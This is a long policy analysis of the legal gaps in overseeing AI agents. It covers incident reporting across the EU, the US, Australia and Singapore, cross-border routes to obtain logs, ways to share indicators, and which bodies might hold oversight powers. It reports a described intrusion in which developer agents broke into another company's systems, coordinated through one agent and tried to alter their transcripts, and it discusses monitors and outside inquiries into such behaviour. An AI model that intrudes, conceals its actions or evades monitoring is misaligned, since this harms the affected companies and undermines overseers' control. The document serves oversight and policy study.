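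The Act is also poorly suited to agents that misuse legitimate access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. If the freight agent logged in to the broker's system with a valid token and booked at a forbidden price, it would probably not have exceeded its access, and the dispute would be about contract or negligence. Such civil claims don't always require intent, but Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

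### Financial firms in the United States

American brokerage firms must supervise their business whether people or software carry it out. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that agents might act beyond their user's authority and that their many steps could make a result hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, how to track their actions and decisions, and where to keep a person involved.

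This guidance creates no new duties, but existing rules already require firms to keep records of some of what an agent does. Firms must keep many business records for three or six years, including orders to buy shares, even if an agent placed them. These rules may not cover the intermediate steps in the agent's reasoning, so a firm could comply by keeping every order and customer message and still be unable to reconstruct why the agent placed an order.

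### Australia and Singapore

By November 2026 the Australian government was planning tougher regulation in response to the Medicare breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Australia's established breach laws mostly bind the organisation that holds the data or runs the system. Under the Privacy Act, that organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. It has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if its impact is significant, and within 72 hours if it is less severe. These laws work well enough when the victim discovers the breach, but in the Medicare case the only party that knew was OpenAI, which was not the victim.

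In January 2026 Singapore's government published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, make named people accountable for it, require human approval at important points and monitor it in use. Although the framework is not binding, organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do. The broker in Singapore could cite the framework when negotiating a contract with the manufacturer, but it would not entitle the broker to the manufacturer's logs.

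### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose a developer's agent gets into another company's server without permission, reads business files that contain no personal data, and leaves. Nobody is hurt and the server keeps running. The table assumes that each country's law applies to the companies involved.

| Rules | Must someone tell a regulator? | Must someone screen agents' actions? | Must someone warn the affected company or give it logs? |
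|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Only if the system is high-risk and its deployer sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployers must monitor high-risk systems | No, though deployers must inform the provider |
| EU, Article 73 | Probably not, because none of the four results occurred | Not under this article | No |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Disputed; within five days under the Code if the breach is serious | Signatories must monitor models after release, but choose the method | No |
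| California, SB 53 | Probably not, unless the agent's deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Not under the incident rules | Not under the incident rules |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | Not under the incident rules | Not under the incident rules |
| FINRA's guidance and existing rules | No duty specific to agents | Brokerage firms must supervise their business | No |
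| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No | No | No |
| Australia's breach laws | Not the developer; the affected company only if it runs critical infrastructure | No general duty | No |
| Singapore's framework | No | Recommended | No |

Other rules may apply to particular companies. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to give early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. That duty again falls on the organisation that suffered the incident, which first has to notice it.

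Only Article 55 could realistically lead to a report to a regulator, and whether it applies is disputed. Duties to screen cover high-risk systems, financial firms and companies that signed the Code. Elsewhere, weak screening duties also undermine the reporting duties, because most deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore never have a deadline to meet. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and none of those days would have counted towards a 72-hour limit.

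The last column has the fewest entries. Article 26 requires an agent's deployer to inform its provider, but not the company whose server the agent entered. Telling a regulator does not fill this gap, because information that the AI Office collects under its new powers over AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include helping a victim repair its servers. No rule in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face whose agents had entered its systems.

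European law already contains a model for such a duty. Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for another to tell that company about a breach without undue delay, whether or not it also has to inform a regulator. A similar rule for agents could require a developer or operator to warn any organisation whose system its agent has entered without permission. The warning could simply list the times, the accounts and network addresses involved, and a person to contact. The sender would have to preserve the full logs but would not have to hand them over at once.

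The duty should begin when staff confirm that the agent got in, even if nobody yet knows why or what it took. If it began with an alert, most warnings could be mistaken, and recipients would soon stop reading them. Waiting for a complete investigation would repeat the delay in the Medicare case. Companies will worry that a warning could be used against them in court. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing could extend to these warnings, as long as the facts in them could still be used as evidence.

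## Who can obtain the logs when several countries are involved?

Suppose that one Saturday the manufacturer's agent makes 18 freight bookings at 7,800 euros each, cancels them all and asks the broker to refund the 140,400 euros to a bank account the broker has never seen. The broker pays, and by Monday the money has gone. A thief may have used the agent's token, a malicious document may have misled the agent, or an employee may have told it to do this.

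The broker's log in Singapore contains valid requests and the new account number. The manufacturer's log in Germany contains the instruction and the tool calls, but the broker may not trust a log kept by the company that wants its money back. The developer's records in the United States could help settle the matter because they may contain an independent copy of the text the model received before it asked for the refund. Police and courts can normally compel disclosure only within their own country, so no single police force or court can normally order all three companies to produce their records.

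### What companies can do themselves

The quickest way to obtain logs is to ask the company that holds them, but no law obliges it to reply, so an answer may come within an hour or never. According to EUbusiness, US communications providers set their own policies on voluntary requests from foreign police, but American law bars them from giving message content to foreign authorities. The customer's consent generally lifts this ban, so the manufacturer could request its own agent's records from the developer and pass them on.

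Voluntary requests often work for police. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) gives a success rate of 76% for EU authorities' requests to service providers in 2024, the highest since the series began. But Google and Meta received 82% of the requests in the sample, so the figure is weak evidence about AI developers and even weaker evidence about freight brokers.

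A contract can require companies to share logs that they would otherwise share only voluntarily. The manufacturer and the broker could agree to keep their logs for six months, to preserve them within a day of a complaint and to exchange all entries with a given task number within three working days. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The broker has no contract with the American developer, and a company that an agent breaks into may have no contract with anyone involved.

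If a company refuses, the other side can sue. Section 1782, a US statute, lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a company in its district to produce documents. The case need not involve a crime, but the judge may refuse, and a contested application can take months. American courts have generally held that communications providers need not disclose message content in civil cases. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to an AI developer's records of tool calls.

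### What police and prosecutors can demand

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. A German prosecutor who wanted the broker's log would apply to Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers. According to the Chambers' *Mutual Legal Assistance*, a country that has no treaty with Singapore must promise to help it in a similar future case. For a production order, the country must also certify that its own law could compel someone to hand over the same material. In urgent cases, the prosecutor may email a copy of the request but should still send the original to the Chambers' street address.

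Such requests can take months. A 2010 treaty governs those between the EU and the United States. Lawfare reports that both the US Department of Justice and Europol think there are too many requests for electronic evidence to be handled promptly under the treaty.

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster alternative. It allows agreements that let another country's authorities send orders, including orders for content, directly to American providers. According to Lawfare, the other country must protect human rights and privacy, and may not use the agreement to target a US person. Only the United Kingdom (since 2022) and Australia (since 2024) have agreements in force. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that talks with the EU were well advanced until the US administration changed in 2025, and are now frozen. German and Singaporean police therefore cannot use this route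 to send orders to the developer.

Australia's agreement might not have helped with the Medicare breach either. The Act counts a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so Australian police probably could not have used the agreement to target OpenAI's records of its own agents.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a judicial authority in one member state send an order directly to a service provider established or represented in another. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that it does not matter where the provider stores the data. Providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

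*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes the deadlines. A provider must normally produce the data within 10 days. It has 8 hours in an emergency, which means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one caused by damage to critical infrastructure. A separate order can require it to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, while the authorities prepare their request.

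A prosecutor can order the release of a subscriber's identity, but a judge must issue or approve an order for metadata or content. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that consists mainly of attacks on computer systems. The theft of the refund would probably qualify, since German law punishes computer fraud with up to five years in prison.

The prosecutor could then send an order to the developer's representative in Ireland, if the developer has one there and the Regulation covers its service. The covered services include messaging and online services that store users' data. The broker's booking system probably falls outside them. So do financial services, so the prosecutor could not use the order to trace the refund through the banks.

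An order for content may also require an American developer to break American law. The developer can object, and a court then weighs each country's interest, so the answer may take much longer than 10 days. National preparations are late too. DFRLab reports that in March 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states for not fully enacting the accompanying directive, which requires providers to name a representative. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU base, passed its law on 15 July. Denmark is not bound by the Regulation, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*.

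The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, would reach more countries. *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2022) would let police order a foreign provider to identify a subscriber. If the provider did not comply within 30 days, or any longer period the order set, the police would have to go through the provider's government. That government should try to serve the order within 45 days, and the provider would then have up to 20 days to produce subscriber data or 45 to produce metadata. Obtaining metadata could therefore take 90 days after a complete request.

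The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists only four, along with 52 signatories that include Germany and the United States but not Singapore. A newer United Nations convention is even further from taking effect. It has 96 signatures, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, and the United States has not signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

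| Route | Who can use it | Time | Main limit in the freight case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Anyone | Hours to never | The other side may refuse |
| Contract | The companies that signed it | As agreed | The developer has no contract with the broker |
| Mutual legal assistance | Governments | Often months | Criminal cases only |
| CLOUD Act agreement | British and Australian authorities | No fixed period in the Act | Neither Germany nor Singapore has one |
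| e-Evidence Regulation | Authorities in EU countries except Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Does not cover the banks or, probably, the broker |
| Second Protocol | Authorities of countries that ratify it | 30 to 90 days | Not yet in force |

### When nobody intended a crime

The routes in the last four rows of the table depend on a criminal case. If a thief used the agent's token, the police can try them. If the agent misread the broker's cancellation rules and copied the wrong account number from an old email, there may be no crime to investigate, because the main computer offences require intent. The companies would still need the same logs to find out what happened, but they would have to rely on goodwill, their contract or a civil court to get them.

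An investigation can still begin before anyone knows whether a person was behind the action, as when Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In such a case, investigators could lose their power to demand records just as they learn which ones they need.

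Differences between national laws add to the problem, because many treaties let a country refuse to help unless the conduct is also a crime under its own law. The Second Protocol makes this requirement easier to meet by allowing the two countries to name or categorise the offence differently. It would not help if one country punished careless supervision of an agent and the other punished only deliberate intrusion.

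### Rules that hold records back

The law may prevent even a willing company from sending its logs. The manufacturer's log contains personal data about J. Brandt and the customer in Jakarta, and the GDPR restricts sending such data outside the EU. If the EU has not recognised the destination's data protection as adequate, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses. The GDPR also allows occasional transfers that are necessary for a legal claim. This exception could cover records of the disputed bookings, but not a daily copy of the whole log.

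A foreign court order does not remove these limits. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, such an order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. American law also restricts the disclosure of content, and DFRLab concludes that only a political agreement can resolve the conflict between EU and American law.

Transfers to the United States currently rely largely on an arrangement that the EU's highest court may strike down, as it did with two earlier ones in 2015 and 2020. Tech Policy Press reports that judges were not expected to hear arguments in the latest challenge before the end of 2026. A monitoring system that depends on sending every European log to the United States could therefore lose its legal basis at short notice.

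China's controls are stricter in one respect, because its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Separate export rules cover sending data to a private company abroad. They require a government security assessment for data classed as "important" and for large amounts of personal data, with exemptions for many smaller transfers. If the manufacturer had used a Chinese developer's model, hosted in China, the developer would have needed official approval to give a German prosecutor its copy of the logs.

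Professional secrecy and contracts restrict access to other records. Singapore's banking law protects customer information, so the bank that received the refund can't simply tell the broker who owns the account. A developer may have promised its business customers not to disclose their data unless the law requires it. Such a promise keeps the manufacturer's suppliers from learning its spending limit, but it also stops the broker from getting the developer's copy without the manufacturer's consent or a court order.

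### Logs that expire before the request arrives

A company can also lose evidence by following its normal deletion schedule. Europol and Eurojust report that investigators still lose evidence because retention periods are short or nonexistent, and that the new European rules and the Second Protocol do not address this.

If the broker deletes its logs after 90 days and the manufacturer discovers a problem after 54, the longest it could have taken OpenAI to find the Medicare breach, 36 days remain to obtain them. The e-Evidence Regulation's 10-day deadline would fit within that time if the regulation covered the broker, but mutual legal assistance would probably take longer. The manufacturer should therefore ask for the logs to be preserved on the day it discovers the problem, before arguing about disclosure. Preserving logs reveals nothing and costs little, so a company has less reason to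 refuse. The Budapest Convention already lets its members, including Germany and the United States, ask each other to have stored data preserved for at least 60 days.

None of these routes is fast enough to stop an agent. At the rate seen on the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take nearly 77,000 actions during a 10-day deadline and almost 700,000 in 90 days. The 8-hour deadline is shorter but applies only to emergencies, and an intruder that steals data without endangering anyone does not qualify. Legal orders can help establish what happened and who should pay, but stopping an agent depends on information that companies can exchange within minutes.

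### Sharing clues and rules instead of logs

Companies that have suffered an intrusion often share indicators of compromise. These are details, such as a network address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or a server name, that may reveal the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face extracted such indicators from its log of the July attack.

Germany, Singapore and the United States each have a national incident-response team that can pass on indicators. The broker could send Singapore's team the new bank account number, the address the requests came from and the time of the first request. The team could forward these to its German counterpart, which would ask companies to search their own logs. A company that found a match could get in touch without showing its log to anyone else.

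Personal data law still applies, since a network address can identify a person. But the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest and mentions incident-response teams. False matches are a more practical difficulty, because thousands of a cloud provider's customers may share one address.

Indicators quickly go out of date if an agent changes its address or account, but a rule that describes behaviour can last longer. For example, the broker could circulate a rule that flags agents that cancel more than five bookings in an hour and then change the refund account. Each company would run the rule on its own log and return only the number of matches.

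Running the same rule on every company's logs is harder when log formats differ, because the rule has to find the same fields in each. A rule can also expose confidential information. If a competitor submitted a rule to check whether any agent had booked freight to Jakarta for more than 7,500 euros, even a yes or no would reveal a business secret. Each company should therefore review a rule before running it, and refuse rules that match only a few named people or transactions.

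### Finding a shared credential without showing the rest

Two companies sometimes need to compare lists that neither can reveal. Suppose the manufacturer finds three unfamiliar credentials in its agent's memory, and the broker has a list of two credentials stolen from it. A match would mean that the two companies are probably investigating the same event. Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the items two lists share without revealing the others.

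One version relies on the fact that raising a number to the power of 3 and then to the power of 5 gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. This still holds if the companies divide by 47 after each step and keep only the remainder. The example uses tiny numbers to make the arithmetic visible:

1. Both companies use the same hash function to turn each credential into a number.
2. The manufacturer chooses the secret power 3 and the broker chooses 5. Each applies its own power to its own numbers and sends the remainders to the other.
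3. Each applies its secret power to the numbers it has received and returns the results in the same order.
4. Both compare the final numbers.

| Company | Credential | Number | After its own power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | K-17 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Manufacturer | K-42 | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| Manufacturer | K-63 | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| Broker | K-42 | 7 | 28 | **3** |
| Broker | K-80 | 11 | 29 | 43 |

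The number 3 appears in both lists, so each company knows that the other also holds K-42. The manufacturer sees the broker's other credential only as 29 and 43, and can't work backwards to K-80 without the broker's secret power. With numbers this small, it could find that power by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

Exchanging ordinary fingerprints would be simpler. It works for long random credentials but is unsafe for values the other company can guess, such as the spending limit discussed earlier or a network address. There are about 4.3 billion addresses in the older standard format, and a modern graphics card can calculate all their fingerprints within seconds. The broker could compare these with the manufacturer's list and recover every address. Adding a random number before hashing protects the spending limit but would not help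 here. Both companies would have to add the same number for their fingerprints to match, so the broker could include it in its guesses.

With private set intersection, the broker can't test a guess unless the manufacturer applies its secret exponent to it. The broker could still cheat by filling its own list with guesses, so the two companies should agree on a maximum list length. Each company also learns how many items are on the other's list, unless the other adds dummy entries.

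### What would have connected OpenAI and Hugging Face sooner?

About a week passed between Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion and the match of credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States, so the main obstacle was that Hugging Face did not know whom to ask, rather than a border. Legal routes would not have shortened the delay, because a court order also needs an addressee. An order for details of the owner of the outside account that both companies had come across would have identified a user whose credentials the agents had taken, not OpenAI.

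Even with the right name, getting the logs quickly would have been a problem. The e-Evidence Regulation did not yet apply, but if it had, the response to an order issued on 13 July with a 10-day deadline would have been due on 23 July, three days after the companies found the match themselves.

Sharing indicators was the most promising route. Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July described the attack in general terms, without server or account names. If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's package server by then and had shared it, OpenAI could probably have recognised it on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer. That would have saved three days. Circulating the name privately through an incident-response team on 13 or 14 July could have saved about six days, without revealing to the attacker, whoever that was, what the defenders knew.

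A shared rule might have worked as well, if OpenAI had agreed to search its network logs for connections to the outside account. Private set intersection would have made little difference, because OpenAI did not find the Hugging Face credentials until 20 July, and by then it knew whom to contact. The method would be more useful if companies, or a permanent clearing house, ran it automatically every night on any unfamiliar credentials found in agents' files. The Hugging Face credentials had been on OpenAI's server since the morning of the first breach, so a nightly comparison could have found the match by 12 July. That would have required a program to collect them and Hugging Face to list all its valid credentials without waiting to learn which ones were stolen.

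## Who would hold oversight?

Somebody would have to run a nightly comparison of stolen credentials, choose which ones to include and decide what happens after a match. The same organisation doesn't have to do all of this. Oversight of agents consists of five powers:

1. Setting the patterns, such as a rule that flags more than 17 bookings in a day.
2. Seeing the logs, by reading them or running a search on them.
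3. Judging the alerts, which means deciding whether each one is correct.
4. Stopping an agent, by refusing its requests, withdrawing its credentials or cutting off its model.
5. Hearing complaints from people and companies that a decision has harmed, and putting the harm right.

Some ways of dividing oversight roles are risky. A company that both sets the patterns and judges the alerts can hide an embarrassing problem by raising the threshold for an alert. A company that can stop agents but never has to hear complaints has little reason to be careful about which agents it stops.

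Eight kinds of organisation could hold some of these powers. The table shows their present position.

| Candidate | Powers it has now | What it can see | Reason to look away | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets patterns for its own monitor, judges the alerts, can cut off the model | Text going to and from the model | Bad publicity, fines, delayed products | Shareholders, customers, the AI Office in the EU |
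| Operator | Sets the agent's limits, judges alerts about it, can switch it off | The instruction and every tool call | Wants the work done, and may itself be the offender | Owners, customers, courts |
| Receiving organisation | Sets rules for its own systems, can refuse requests | Whatever reaches its systems | May not want to admit a breach or lose a customer | Its own customers and regulators |
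| Cloud or gateway provider | Can shut down machines or block calls | Rented machines, or the calls that pass through the gateway | Earns more when agents do more | Paying customers |
| Independent assessor | Sees some logs by agreement | Whatever the company shows it | Needs further invitations | Its board, funders and readers |
| National regulator or institute | Ranges from giving advice to imposing fines | What companies report or hand over | May favour domestic companies | Government, parliament, courts |
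| Industry clearing house | Circulates warnings | What its members send | Its members pay for it | Its members |
| International body | Makes recommendations | What governments send | Depends on its most powerful members | Member governments |

Almost no organisation is required to hear complaints. In the EU, anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but stopping a lawful agent by mistake would not normally be a breach.

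### The companies that handle the action

Developers already do much of the oversight. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement for a developer's own agents, in which monitor models flag suspicious activity and human reviewers decide how to respond. A developer can also spot a pattern across many customers, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025, and cut off the model everywhere at once. But it can't cut off a copy of a freely downloadable model on someone else's server, and its reviewers are judging their own employer. Outsiders have also found faults developers missed. According to METR, three-week stress tests found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October.

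The operator is best placed to judge ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong port, because it knows what instructions the agent received. But it should not judge its own misconduct, and a small operator may have nobody on duty at night.

The receiving organisation suffers the damage, so it has a strong reason to look for intruders, but it may also stop harmless agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of protecting its advertising business. Whoever was right, a shop that can block agents for security reasons can also block them to hurt a competitor.

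A gateway can block a call before it takes effect, whichever model the agent uses. That makes it a good place to enforce a spending limit, but it often lacks the information needed to apply less exact rules. A cloud provider has less precise control, since shutting down the manufacturer's rented servers might also shut down its payroll. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop models, so they would sometimes be judging their own products or a rival's.

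### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

An outside assessor has no stake in the product. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what such an assessor can find out and how far it still depends on the company under investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They published their report on 26 August.

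The agreement set seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents concealed their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period included the alerts of 27 June and 5 July but not the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers therefore had no mandate to judge how staff had handled the two early alerts.

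The researchers could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Until that visit, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project. They then learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report could have missed this agent's role as coordinator.

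They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. To read the transcripts, they used free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that this model misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. Their report states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no fee and stands by its conclusions, but discloses that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement during drafting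 and redaction.

Critics doubt that such work is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority applies equally to the inquiry at OpenAI, where every visit required an invitation.

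The inquiry is credible on the seven questions because it revealed facts unflattering to OpenAI, including the number of agents involved and their attempts to alter transcripts, and because its published terms let readers see what it left out. But OpenAI had a say in which questions the researchers could ask, so the inquiry was not an independent review of OpenAI's oversight. The researchers had only part of one of the five powers, a limited view of the logs for six days.

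### Proposals for longer access

The day before that agreement, METR had published a more ambitious plan for such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR called for: running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and using classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the researchers got most of the transcripts and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

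In October, METR followed this with a proposal for access by outside assessors, which aims to keep the public better informed about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers at OpenAI, had already explained in a personal capacity why the public needs the evidence itself. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. An auditor can certify company accounts against an agreed standard, but without such a standard for AI risk, a certificate would give only the assessor's opinion, and outsiders would need the evidence to check it.

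The companies have promised outside oversight faster than methods for it have developed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

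That pledge leaves much of the detail to the companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI published its own principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that staff ignored an alert. People also disagree about which assessors to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

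These are the main terms of four arrangements so far:

| Assessment | Length | What the assessor can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days | Transcripts, the agents' messages, staff interviews | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
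| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; staff statements need its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

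Anthropic gave the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment and workspace. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is in a good financial position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still depends on companies for the access it needs to do this work.

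### Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team is examining whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

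*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that nobody read a group of alerts for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers might never learn about the alerts.

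By early December, the pilot's scope was in dispute. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed it, which might prevent a definite answer to the pilot's main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In November, safety researchers had criticised the whole programme for falling far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

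Transluce accepted a stricter limit. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so the same rule would have kept most of METR's findings from the public. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving it only to the managers it concerns. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or refused.

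The most useful plan for monitoring is a list of claims that a developer would make and outsiders would test. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) starts with the claims that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. An assessor could test the first claim by counting unmonitored sessions, and the second by planting known bad sessions and checking how many the monitors detect. Estimates of coverage and the detection rate would then come from someone other than the company selling the product.

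### Regulators and government institutes

A regulator can act without a developer's consent. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand documents, as it has from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawing a model would affect every customer, so it is a poor way to stop one faulty agent. In the United States, companies mostly choose whether to admit assessors. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation compulsory. It draws on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four large developers, including Google and Meta, let METR examine their strongest internal models. Their participation shows that compulsory evaluation is technically possible, though companies may share less when compelled than when they volunteer.

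The British AI Security Institute tests models before release, publishes research and advises the government, but it has no legal power to demand logs, stop an agent or decide a complaint. Like METR, it relies on developers' cooperation, although it answers to ministers and is publicly funded. Companies may tell an advisory institute more than they would tell a regulator because they have less to fear from it, but they can also ignore its advice.

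The main objection to giving a public authority more power is that it could use agents' logs for other purposes, such as finding undeclared sales. The authority's powers also end at the border, so Singapore's regulator could order the broker to block the freight agent but couldn't demand an explanation from the manufacturer.

### What the financial model achieved

Banks have dealt with the same border problem for decades. A bank screens its customers' payments and reports suspicious ones to its country's financial intelligence unit, a public office that combines the reports with other records and passes promising cases to investigators. The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989, sets common standards and has countries assess one another. The Egmont Group, founded in 1995, links more than 170 national units through a secure network.

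In the refund fraud from the previous section, Singapore's bank secrecy law prevented the bank from naming the recipient of the 140,400 euros to the broker. The bank could report the account to Singapore's unit, which could share the name with its German counterpart without waiting for a treaty request. The German unit would need permission before passing the name on or using it as evidence. An investigation of agents also needs a quick way to exchange clues, separate from the slower process of obtaining proof.

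The system has had less success in taking money from criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, put the share of laundered criminal money that authorities seize or freeze at well under 1%, and probably around 0.2%. The estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out crimes that the system deterred. The system also places a considerable burden on banks and their customers. Most bank alerts are false, and some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms, because checking them costs more than they bring in. Laws against tipping off suspects can prevent a bank from explaining why it delayed a payment, so an innocent customer may have nothing specific to contest.

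Agents are harder to supervise than payments. A bank transfer has to pass through a licensed company that has checked its customer's identity, while anyone can run an agent on a private server. Payments have standard fields for payer, payee and amount, but an agent's action could be almost anything. Most countries define money laundering in similar terms, but they have no common list of forbidden agent behaviour. Payment records also remain useful for years. American banks normally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, which would be far too slow for agents.

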